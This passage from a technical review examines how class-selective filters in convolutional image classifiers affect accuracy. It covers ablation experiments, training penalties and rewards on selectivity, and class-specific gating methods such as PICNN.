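4. Restore the filter before testing the next one (single ablation), or leave it silent and add another (cumulative ablation).

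Cumulative ablation produces a curve of accuracy against the share of filters silenced. The larger the area under the curve, the better the network tolerates the removals. Researchers can remove the filters in random order, in order of a score such as class selectivity, or greedily, at each step choosing the filter whose removal lowers accuracy the most.

To remove a filter, Morcos and colleagues clamped its output to zero, while Zhou and colleagues set its weights and bias to zero. The two methods are equivalent in a plain network with ReLUs, but they can differ when the network uses batch normalization, which may turn the zeros into another constant.

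The replacement value also affects which class loses more accuracy. Filter A from the first section outputs about 9 for dogs and 1 for cars. Replacing its output with 0 changes the dog response by 9 and the car response by 1, so accuracy on dogs is likely to fall more. Replacing it with the overall mean of 5 changes both by 4. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that using the mean did more damage than using zero. One possible reason is that filters with ReLUs often output zero, so later layers have received zeros many times, whereas no photograph puts many filters at their means at once.

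### Networks that memorize and networks that generalize

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks that memorize their training images depend more on individual units. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. To force memorization, they shuffled the labels of some or all of the images, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". They then silenced units in ten random orders and tracked accuracy on the training images, which began near 100% for every network. In the convolutional networks, they silenced filters only in the last three layers.

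Accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, although more shuffling didn't always make it fall faster. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so the network is more likely to depend on a randomly chosen unit.

The contrast also appeared among 200 networks that they trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. These networks had the same architecture and differed only in starting weights, image order and learning rate. The five that generalized best tolerated ablation better than the five that generalized worst. In another set of 192 networks with different training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. They also used this area, without any test images, to choose among 48 settings at a time, and picked one of the best five 83% of the time.

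These experiments removed filters at random, so they show how much a network relies on its filters in general, but not whether the class-selective ones matter more.

### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues silenced one unit at a time and compared the rise in test loss with the unit's class selectivity index. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when silenced. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so silencing more selective filters tended to raise the loss less. In ResNet-50, silencing selective filters did no more harm than silencing others. They found similar results when they used mutual information instead of the index.

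Depth explains part of the negative correlation between a filter's selectivity and the damage caused by silencing it. Selectivity rose from early to late layers, while silencing an early filter did more damage, so pooling the layers would give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any of them. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed none.

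They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance and that highly selective units might even harm a network. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) reported in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* that removing object-selective units from AlexNet improved classification. These units came from fully connected layers, so the result may not apply to convolutional filters.

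Selective filters can also look unimportant simply because each one affects few classes. If a filter outputs zero for every image of a class, removing it changes nothing for that class. Removing a filter that responds to only one of 1,000 equally common classes can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every image of that class. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, the limit is 10 percentage points, so this is a weaker explanation for the result there.

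### Losses that the average conceals

Zhou and colleagues repeated the single-filter ablations but recorded the accuracy of each class. They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One fifth-layer filter in the Places version of AlexNet responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Silencing another filter, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

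The same arithmetic applies to any large set of classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. If accuracy on one class falls by 50 points, the network misclassifies 25 more images out of 50,000, and overall accuracy falls by 0.05 points. If five other classes each gain 10 points, they cancel the loss and overall accuracy doesn't change. For the bed filter, the losses on youth hostels and bedrooms account for (23 + 15)/365 = 0.10 points, about half of the reported overall drop.

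For more than half of the fifth-layer filters in the Places network, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. No single removal in the three layers examined lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Picking the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage somewhat. If an ablation changed 2% of the answers at random, half for the better and half for the worse, the worst-hit of the 365 classes in Places, which has 200 test images per class, would still appear to lose about 3 points. In ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, the worst-hit class would appear to lose about 8. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far too large to be explained this way, but a 10-point loss on ImageNet would be less convincing evidence of real damage.

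Zhou and colleagues also tested whether removing a random direction in the layer's responses does as much damage as removing a filter. They rotated the responses at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. This lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing a real filter did, so the class-specific information was at least partly concentrated in individual filters.

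The size of the loss was only loosely related to selectivity. David Barrett and Ari Morcos, who worked on the original ablations, discussed the reply in a review with Jakob Macke, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018). The three reported a correlation of about −0.22 between selectivity and the largest class loss (negative because a loss counts as a negative change). They called it significant but fairly weak, since some highly selective units were critical for a class but many were unimportant.

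Selectivity was better at predicting which class would be harmed most when a filter was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the filters of three copies of AlexNet, then used it to predict the most harmed class for each filter in two other copies. Given a filter's selectivity for every class, the classifier was right 38% of the time. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, though always guessing the most common answer would do better than that.

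The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Removing a class-selective filter usually has little effect on overall accuracy, but it may greatly affect accuracy on one or a few classes. The filter's selectivity score doesn't reliably predict whether those classes will be affected.

### Class-selective filters early in training

Both groups ablated networks after training had finished. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues instead ablated ten copies of ResNet-50 at different points during 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. They divided the network into four successive modules and silenced channels cumulatively in each, either starting with the most class-selective or in random order.

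Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last. In the first and third modules, removing the selective channels did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the damage from random removal stayed roughly constant. This pattern was less clear in the second module.

In these three modules, removing selective channels did more damage early in training than later, but even in the early epochs it did less damage than removing channels at random. In the last module, removing selective channels did more damage than random removal throughout training. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in late layers when they silenced one filter at a time. Cumulative removal may explain the difference, because it eventually silences the other filters that could compensate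 for the loss of the first.

To test whether early selectivity helps a network learn, Ranadive and colleagues added a penalty on class selectivity in the first three modules. They plotted the effects as curves without stating the size of the gaps, but the pattern is clear:

| When the strong penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start of training | Much lower, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
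| From the start, for four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Almost the same as without the penalty |

They concluded that class-selective channels are essential during the first epoch of training, and that the ones in the early and intermediate layers of a trained network are left over from that period. They speculated that the network is almost linear at first, so late layers can use class information from early layers as a crude shortcut.

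The timing is good evidence that something about the first epoch is special, but it isn't clear that selectivity is the reason. Rewarding selectivity during the first epoch, even mildly, also harmed the network. Ranadive and colleagues took this to mean that the network normally develops roughly the right amount of selectivity, but a network that has barely begun to learn might also be sensitive to any strong interference. "Essential" also seems too strong, because the networks caught up once the penalty stopped.

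### Filters that work in groups

Removing a single filter may have little effect because many filters contribute to the same classification. Zhou and colleagues removed fifth-layer filters greedily and found that accuracy on a class fell by about 28 points on average without its five most important filters, and by more than 40 without its top ten. Removing the same number at random had a negligible effect.

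Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, looked for groups of units that act together. They trained three copies of a small network with three convolutional layers of 64 filters each, one each on handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. The networks tolerated small ablations well, so the researchers silenced half of a layer at a time, using 100 random selections. The damage varied widely between classes. In the network for Japanese characters, silencing half of the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one class and only 0.4 on another.

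They also drew a map of all the units in each network, placing units close together if they responded similarly to the test images. They coloured the map in three ways: by how active each unit was for an image of a class, by its class selectivity, and by a third score based on single ablations,

$$\mathrm{AES}=\frac{\Delta_{\max}-\Delta_{\text{else}}}{\Delta_{\max}+\Delta_{\text{else}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in accuracy for any class and $\Delta_{\text{else}}$ is the average change for the others. If silencing a unit costs one class 20 points and the others 1 point on average, the score is 19/21 = 0.90.

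Each colouring revealed clusters of units for particular classes, but the clusters didn't match. The units most selective for a class weren't necessarily the most active for it. In the clothing network, almost three times as many units had their most selective effect on trousers as on the next class in the dataset, and silencing a few units improved accuracy on that class. Meyes and colleagues concluded that no single measure describes a unit's role.

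This supports the view that response and importance are different properties, but it doesn't show what the clusters do, because the researchers silenced single units and random halves of layers, never one of the clusters they had found. They acknowledged that a single ablation can't distinguish a unit that is important in itself from one that lies on an important path. They also reported a correlation of 0.68 between the number of units that most affected a class and how easy the class was to separate, but only in the clothing network. That was the strongest of six such correlations, each across ten classes, so it could easily be due to chance.

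More recent work groups channels by their effect on the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top answer. They then searched for sets of channels that tended to contribute together and matched these sets to ImageNet classes. For the "black widow" class, silencing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognize little except black widows.

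Across the 1,000 classes, disabling a class took fewer channels when they were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation. Melander and colleagues tested the sets of channels on images from the same collection they had used to find them, which may have made the effects look larger, but both methods had this advantage. The result fits the earlier distinction between responding to a class and supporting it.

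Researchers can also choose channels by the part of an image they represent. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks channels by how strongly they relate to the tail of one Birman cat. With 70% of the channels removed, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the tail-related channels were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when the tail-related channels were removed last. The large number of channels involved suggests that information about the tail was widely spread.

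Removing a single feature can have almost no effect, even when researchers have separated it from the others. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a second network to re-express an aircraft classifier's responses as features, only a few of which are active at once. Suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed the predicted class, even for the 50 images that activated that feature most.

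### Filters chosen for within-class discrimination

No published study appears to have selected convolutional filters because they separate subclasses, silenced them, and measured the result. The four invented filters show what such an experiment would need to measure. Ignoring the ReLU, setting a filter to zero removes its mean response from each subclass:

| Filter | Spaniel | Husky | Sedan | Truck | Where a loss would probably appear |
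|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | recognizing dogs |
| B | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | recognizing spaniels as dogs |
| C | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | telling subclasses apart |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | none of these in particular |

Class accuracy could detect the loss of A. It would understate the loss of B, since a 40-point drop for spaniels is only a 20-point drop for dogs. It might miss the loss of C, because C gives dogs and cars the same average response. Detecting that loss would require subclass labels and a separate classifier that predicts the subclass from the layer's responses before and after the ablation. The averaging problem is also worse for subclasses. If a class has ten equally common subclasses and one of them loses 50 points, the class loses 5 points, and overall accuracy across 1,000 classes falls by 0.005 points.

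There are hints that ablation can impair recognition of only part of a class. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, silenced single units in a small, fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. In a plot that placed similar digits close together, most of the misclassified digits in a class lay near one another. This suggests that a unit can matter for one way of writing a digit and not for others, but the researchers hadn't chosen the units for that property.

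*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) comes closest to choosing units by these categories. It aims to remove spurious bias, such as recognizing waterbirds by the water behind them. Within one class, it compares a unit's responses to images the network classifies correctly and images it gets wrong. If the median response is higher for the errors, the method sets the unit to zero and then retrains the last layer. For example, a unit that helps recognize landbirds might be active for waterbirds photographed on land and cause the network to misclassify them. But these two groups of images depend on the network's mistakes, so they needn't correspond to subclasses such as breeds. Retraining the last layer also affects the final accuracy, so that accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of setting the units to zero.

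*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a related experiment, which suppressed the 10% most face-selective units in a model's vision encoder and tested whether the model could still identify individual faces, a within-category task. The paper concludes that face recognition depends on these units and not on those selective for other categories. Because the units were chosen for separating faces from other things, the experiment shows that class-selective units can support within-class discrimination. It does not show what suppressing units chosen for telling faces apart would do.

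### Redundancy, compensation and unfamiliar inputs

The network may use a filter even if removing it has little effect, because another filter may duplicate it. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found the same problem with whole blocks in image classifiers that combine two types of processing block. Removing all blocks of one type reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing them one by one. These figures don't apply to filters, but removing filters one by one can also understate how much the network relies on them.

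Later parts of a network can also partly restore the answer by reacting to the missing input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) discusses this self-repair in language models and warns that it can make a component seem less important than it is. Retraining after an ablation, as in the pruning experiments, allows much more compensation.

Compensation can also happen during the original training. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet in which dropout randomly silenced half of the fifth-layer filters in each training batch. Silencing one of these filters afterwards did much less damage to the worst-hit class. But silencing a fourth-layer filter did more damage, so the class-specific information seems to have become more concentrated there.

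Ablation can also overstate a filter's importance, because it can do damage that has little to do with the information the filter carried. Suppose a fur filter and a dog-face filter always respond together. Silencing one gives the later layers a combination of responses that never occurred in training, and they may process it badly. The combinations become more unfamiliar as a cumulative ablation removes more filters.

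Kousar and Zia compared each ablation with a control of the same size. They took the change that removing a block would cause, shuffled it across channels, and added the shuffled version at the same place. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled one, the extra damage is due to what the block computed. In the smallest of their MambaVision networks, the two were almost equally harmful, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention blocks, the real ablation was worse by up to 4.2 points. Most filter ablations lack such a control, although the random directions that Zhou and colleagues removed served a similar purpose.

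Dropout silences units during training, and Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with it lost little training accuracy until the share of silenced units exceeded the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in networks that had memorized random labels than in those trained on real ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that a memorizing network can copy information into just enough units to survive the dropout. The same initial tolerance could also arise because the networks were trained with missing inputs, and the ablation curve alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

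## Training networks to be more or less class-selective

Ablating a filter shows how much a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network had to learn class-selective filters or would have classified images better without them. To find out, researchers have to change selectivity during training, while every layer can still adapt.

Some researchers train networks to be more or less class-selective to find out how selectivity affects accuracy, and others do it to make filters easier to interpret. Their results seem to conflict. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos found that extra class selectivity lowered accuracy, while researchers who build class-specific filters report little or no loss of accuracy.

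### Adding selectivity to the loss

Leavitt and Morcos added the class selectivity index to the loss, so that training would change selectivity as well:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI},\qquad \mu_{SI}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l}SI_u.$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. In the second term, $SI_u$ is the index of unit $u$, $L$ is the number of layers and $U_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$. Averaging within each layer first prevents the later layers, which have more units, from dominating. The average leaves out the output layer because its units have to be class-selective.

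A negative coefficient $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity, a positive one rewards it, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect. With $\alpha=-1$, a mean selectivity index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. For comparison, the cross-entropy for an image is 0.69 when the network assigns the correct class a probability of 50%.

Most of the experiments used ResNet18 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. At each value of $\alpha$, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of the network from different random starting points. Without the extra term, mean test accuracy was 51.57%. With $\alpha=-1$ it was 53.60%, a gain of 2 percentage points that is much larger than the uncertainty in either average. They ran similar experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet20 and a network based on VGG16:

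| Network and dataset | Mean index without penalty | Mean index with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | not significant |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
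| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

A ResNet50 trained on Tiny ImageNet also gained more than 1 point. These results are good evidence that networks can classify images well with very little class selectivity, at least as the index measures it. It's less certain that selectivity was lowering ResNet18's accuracy. Many penalties improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, and this one might have done so for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Training networks with a similarly strong penalty on some irrelevant property of the units would help to settle the question.

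When the penalty was strong enough to push the mean index below about 0.10, ResNet18's accuracy fell below its original level. This may explain why, in Ranadive and colleagues' experiments, a strong penalty applied from the start of training did lasting damage to ResNet-50.

### The cost of more selectivity

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value Leavitt and Morcos tried, $\alpha=0.1$. At $\alpha=5$, ResNet18's accuracy was about 25%. Networks penalized for selectivity at a strength of 2 were 6 points more accurate than networks rewarded for it at the same strength.

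The reward might have harmed the networks through some side effect, so Leavitt and Morcos tested several possibilities:

- **Dead units.** In ResNet20, strong rewards left many units with an output of zero for every image. Replacing the ReLU with a version that lets through a fraction of each negative value revived all of these units, but accuracy barely improved.
- **Silence.** A unit can get a high index by responding to only a few images of one class. But at $\alpha=0.7$, most ResNet20 units still responded to over 80% of images, and accuracy had already fallen by 5 points.
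- **Fixed preferences.** The reward might have locked each unit into the class it happened to prefer early on. Almost every unit changed its preferred class at least once, though, and phasing in the reward gradually gave similar results.

They also applied the extra term to only part of the network. Penalizing selectivity in the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet20's. In the last three layers, the penalty raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet20's. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful in late layers than in early ones. But rewarding it in the last three layers lowered accuracy in both networks, which surprised the researchers because the output that follows has to be class-selective.

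In a 2020 follow-up paper on selectivity and robustness, Leavitt and Morcos tested the same kinds of networks on altered images. Networks with lower selectivity were more robust to ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, but less robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to cause a mistake.

### Selectivity hidden in combinations of units

The penalty applies to individual units, so a network could avoid it by spreading each class signal over several units. Each unit would then have a low selectivity index, but a weighted sum of them would be as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

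They first used canonical correlation analysis, which measures the distance between two sets of responses, ignoring any rotation between them. Penalized networks were farther from unpenalized networks than from one another at every penalty strength except the weakest in ResNet18, and the gap grew with the penalty. The two distances should have been about equal if the penalty had only rotated the selectivity, so it did more than rotate the responses, although the distance alone doesn't show that the lost part was selectivity.

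As a second, more direct check, they searched each layer for the set of weighted sums with the highest average index. They required the sums to be at right angles to one another so that the search couldn't pick the single most selective direction repeatedly. The highest index they could find fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units. In those last two layers, the highest index stayed almost the same at every strength. Some class selectivity evidently remained there in combinations of units, close to the output, which depends on it.

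Adding a constant to all of a unit's responses also lowers its index, but this doesn't account for the results either. The penalty affected precision and mutual information, which adding a constant doesn't change, and penalizing d′ instead of the index gave similar results.

Two invented filters show how a network could classify images even when neither its units nor their weighted sums separate the classes. Filter C is from the first section, and F is new.

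| Filter | Spaniel | Husky | Sedan | Truck | Dog mean | Car mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

C and F both have an index of 0, and so does any weighted sum of them with positive weights, because the mean output is the same for dogs and cars. But a later layer can use two ReLU filters to compute the absolute difference between C and F, which is about 0 for dogs and 8 for cars. If each filter has independent noise with a variance of 1, a cut-off at 4 would misclassify fewer than one image in 200. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that correlations between units might separate classes in real networks, as they do in this example.

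C and F both separate subclasses, so low class selectivity is compatible with strong within-class discrimination, and in this example requires it. A penalty on class selectivity could also have the opposite effect and discourage within-class discrimination, because Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index during training from one batch of images at a time. A batch of 4,096 contains only about 20 images of each Tiny ImageNet class. Suppose a filter has a mean of 5 and a variance of 17 for all 200 classes. Its true index is 0, but by chance the highest class mean in a typical batch would be about 7.5, giving an index of 0.2. Reducing the variance within classes would lower this index, and therefore the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos didn't measure within-class discrimination, and the net effect is unknown.

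### Class-specific gates

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that explain a network after training from networks whose structure provides the explanation. Networks with class-specific filters belong to the second group. If a filter serves only one class, a person can read its feature map as evidence for that class without first working out what the filter detects.

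In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues assign filters to classes with a gate matrix $G$. The matrix has a row for each class and a column for each filter in the last convolutional layer, and its entries lie between 0 and 1. For an image of class $y$, the network multiplies each filter's feature map by the filter's entry in row $y$. If the dog row is 1, 1, 0, 0 for filters A to D, the network keeps the maps of A and B for a photograph of a dog and sets those of C and D to zero.

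The network has to classify images both with the gates and without them. If $\tilde y$ is the ordinary prediction and $\tilde y^G$ the gated one, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathrm{CE}(y,\tilde y)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\tilde y^G)+\lambda_2\,d(\lVert G\rVert_1,g),$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The last term penalizes the sum of all gates, $\lVert G\rVert_1$, when it exceeds a limit $g$. Every filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class, so no filter can drop out altogether, but classes may share filters.

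Gates block most of the maps, which makes the learning signal from the gated prediction weak. Liang and colleagues therefore alternate between ordinary and gated epochs. On CIFAR-10, one epoch in three is gated. For each batch in a gated epoch, the procedure has four steps:

1. Predict the classes with the gates in place.
2. Adjust the gates to reduce the last two terms of the loss.
3. Divide each filter's gates by the largest of them, so that the largest is 1, and clip any negative gates to 0.
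4. Adjust the network's weights.

Testing doesn't use the gates, so the finished network doesn't need the label. The table compares its accuracy with that of a network trained the standard way. The PASCAL task used cropped pictures of six kinds of animal.

| Dataset and network | Filters in last layer | Classes | Standard training | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 64 | 10 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
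| PASCAL, ResNet152 | 2,048 | 6 | 84.47% | 85.18% |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 512 | 1,000 | 69.76% | 67.84% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the gates don't reduce accuracy. That's reasonable for the two small tasks, where the differences amount to 23 and 12 test images, but the ImageNet network lost almost 2 points. It also had fewer filters than classes, so not every class could have its own filter. Its gates added up to only about 820, less than one per class. In the CIFAR-10 network, the sum was as low as the rules allow, so each filter served a single class and each class had about six filters.

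To check that the filters had specialized, Liang and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each filter's response and each class, took the highest value for each filter, and averaged these values. On CIFAR-10 the average rose from 0.11 to 0.16. If these values are in nats, the default unit in the software they used, the maximum for one class in ten is 0.33, so the filters were still far from perfect detectors. The ImageNet averages of 0.63 and 0.55 are puzzling, because even a perfect detector of one class among 1,000 equally common ones would score only about 0.008 nats.

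A removal test on CIFAR-10 gave clearer evidence. The gated network could no longer recognize planes without the filters whose gates for "plane" were above 0.5, whereas the standard network passed a similar test.

The gated filters also located objects better. Liang and colleagues marked the area where a filter was most active, then divided its overlap with the animal's true outline by the total area the two covered. For cats, this score averaged 0.38 for single filters in the standard network and 0.47 in the gated one. When they combined all the filters, the scores were 0.37 and 0.40. Gating may not explain all of the difference, because they kept more of the early layers fixed when they trained the gated PASCAL network.

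On CIFAR-10, two kinds of adversarial attack succeeded 14% and 15% of the time against the standard network but only 2% of the time against the gated one. This agrees with the follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, which used different kinds of attack. Liang and colleagues guess that the gates increased the distance between images of the same class and reduced the distance between classes, but say that this needs checking. They didn't measure within-class discrimination, and this guess is the closest they come to discussing it.

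In principle, the gates should discourage some kinds of within-class discrimination and allow others. Filter C responds to spaniels and sedans, and the penalty on the sum of gates discourages using one filter for both classes. Filter B responds only to spaniels, so it could be used for "dog" without extra penalty, alongside another filter that responds to huskies. With six filters per class, a gated network has room for several filters like B in each class.

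### PICNN: sampling a cluster for each class

*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also works on a late convolutional layer, usually the last, but replaces the gates with probabilities and sorts the filters into one cluster per class. A matrix $\mathbf P$ holds the probability $p_{y,i}$ that filter $i$ belongs to the cluster for class $y$. For each image, the method uses the probabilities for the image's class to decide at random, separately for each filter, whether to keep the filter's map or set it to zero. A filter with a probability of 0.8 for "dog" therefore keeps its map for about 80% of dog images. The same classifier then predicts the class once from all the maps and once from the selected maps, and training reduces the sum of the two losses.

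Training requires calculating how a small change in $p_{y,i}$ would affect the loss, but a draw is either 0 or 1 and doesn't change smoothly. Guo and colleagues write the draw as $z_i=p_{y,i}+\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is the difference between the draw and $p_{y,i}$. When they calculate the gradient, they treat $\eta_i$ as a constant, so a small change in $p_{y,i}$ counts as an equal change in $z_i$. They prefer this to Gumbel-Softmax, which approximates the draw smoothly, because Gumbel-Softmax introduces bias, though treating $\eta_i$ as a constant is also an approximation.

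Their first version used the correct label to choose which maps to keep, so the classifier could infer the label from which maps were missing, and the second loss quickly fell to zero. They fixed this by drawing a provisional label from the network's first prediction. This label is often wrong early in training but becomes more reliable as the network improves.

Liang and colleagues' gates also depend on the correct label during training, so they allow the same shortcut. The shortcut can't have inflated the published accuracies, because testing doesn't use the gates, but it could have lowered the gated loss without making the filters more class-specific. However, the removal test suggests that the filters did specialize.

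Guo and colleagues tested PICNN on nine convolutional networks and one vision transformer, using five datasets. They report that it was at least as accurate as the standard networks, with at most 5% more computation. They measured how class-specific the filters were with three scores: accuracy with only the cluster for a class, accuracy with every filter except that cluster, and the mutual information score of Liang and colleagues. All three concern differences between classes, so a cluster of spaniel and husky filters could score as well as a cluster of general dog filters. The scores therefore don't show how PICNN affected within-class discrimination.

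### Fixed groups in a feature-aligned network

*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) assigns filters to classes before training. With ten classes and 200 filters in the last layer, the first 20 filters belong to the first class, the next 20 to the second, and so on. The score for a class is the average of all the values in its 20 maps, divided by the sum of these averages for all the classes. No learned weights connect the maps to the scores. The values in a map can't be negative, so a "dog" filter that responds to a car can only raise the score for the wrong class.

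Their network also keeps each filter's role stable from layer to layer. In an ordinary network, the tenth channel of one layer needn't have anything to do with the tenth channel of the next. Here, layer $L$ makes only a limited change to the maps it receives:

$$X_L=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\left(1-\tfrac1L\right)X_{L-1}+\tfrac1L\tanh F(X_{L-1})\right).$$

$X_L$ is the stack of maps after layer $L$, $F$ is the layer's convolutions, and tanh keeps their contribution between −1 and 1. Apart from the effects of the ReLU and pooling, the final maps are the average of the 24 layers' contributions.

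Averaging the maps for a class gives a heatmap of the regions that support it. Farvardin and Chapman prove that, in the last layer, this heatmap is the same as the one from Grad-CAM, a popular method that normally requires calculating a separate gradient for each class. In one picture of a stork, the early "stork" maps were active over the background grass, and the maps matched Grad-CAM closely only from about the twelfth layer. Assigning filters to classes from the first layer onward therefore doesn't make the early filters class-selective.

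The table shows the accuracy of three versions of the network, all trained without momentum or weight decay, and of the best ResNet trained with both. ImageNet-100 consists of 100 randomly selected ImageNet classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited changes, fixed class groups | 93.13% | 77.03% | 81.78% |
| Limited changes, learned classifier | 93.80% | 75.32% | 77.50% |
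| Ordinary connections, learned classifier | 92.97% | 75.07% | 76.98% |
| Best ResNet, standard training | 94.89% | 78.10% | 83.44% |

The first two rows differ only in how the network turns its last maps into class scores. Fixed groups lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and 4.3 on ImageNet-100. This is the best evidence that class-specific filters can help accuracy. It is limited because the learned classifier has many more weights to fit and might have benefited more from weight decay, and because the ResNets with standard training beat every version.

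Farvardin and Chapman did not calculate a selectivity index or measure within-class discrimination. In their design, much as with the gates, a "dog" filter that responds only to spaniels still helps, but one that also responds to sedans does harm. Because the score averages the maps in a group, however, the spaniel filter contributes nothing when the picture shows a husky, and other filters have to compensate.

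### How far the results conflict

Leavitt and Morcos found a loss of accuracy and Liang and colleagues didn't, but both groups trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, so the network and dataset can't explain the difference. The layers they targeted more likely do. Leavitt and Morcos usually changed selectivity throughout the network, while Liang and colleagues' gates act on the last convolutional layer, where selectivity seems least harmful. But Leavitt and Morcos also found that rewarding selectivity in just the last three layers lowered accuracy. They didn't test the last layer alone, so the difference in layers could still explain part of the conflict.

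The constraints also differ, because a reward for the index keeps pushing every unit toward a value of 1, whereas gates only require that a class's own filters be enough to recognize it. Two thirds of the CIFAR-10 epochs also had no gates, so the resulting filters may have been only slightly more selective than usual. Liang and colleagues report only one accuracy for each network and could easily have missed a loss of half a point, whereas Leavitt and Morcos averaged over 20 copies. None of these papers calculates the index for the gated networks and then uses the reward to bring ordinary networks to the same level, which a fair comparison would require.

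The number of filters per class may matter as well. The gates lowered accuracy on ImageNet, where the network had about one filter for every two classes. Fixed groups improved accuracy on ImageNet-100, where each class had six filters. This can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet20 has six filters per class in its last layer and still lost accuracy when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity.

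Some of the conflict is only about goals. Leavitt and Morcos judged selectivity by its effect on accuracy, so a 2-point loss counts against it. Someone who has to check a network's decisions might accept the same loss to get filters that are easier to interpret.

Within-class discrimination might help explain why extra selectivity lowers accuracy. If filter B began to respond to huskies as strongly as to spaniels, its index would rise from 0.67 to 0.80, but it would no longer distinguish the two breeds. Rewarding class selectivity could therefore remove the separation of subclasses that Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found in networks that generalize well. Researchers could test this directly by training networks on the 20 superclass labels of CIFAR-100 at several values of $\alpha$, with and without gates, and using the 100 class labels to see whether subclass selectivity and test accuracy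 fall together.

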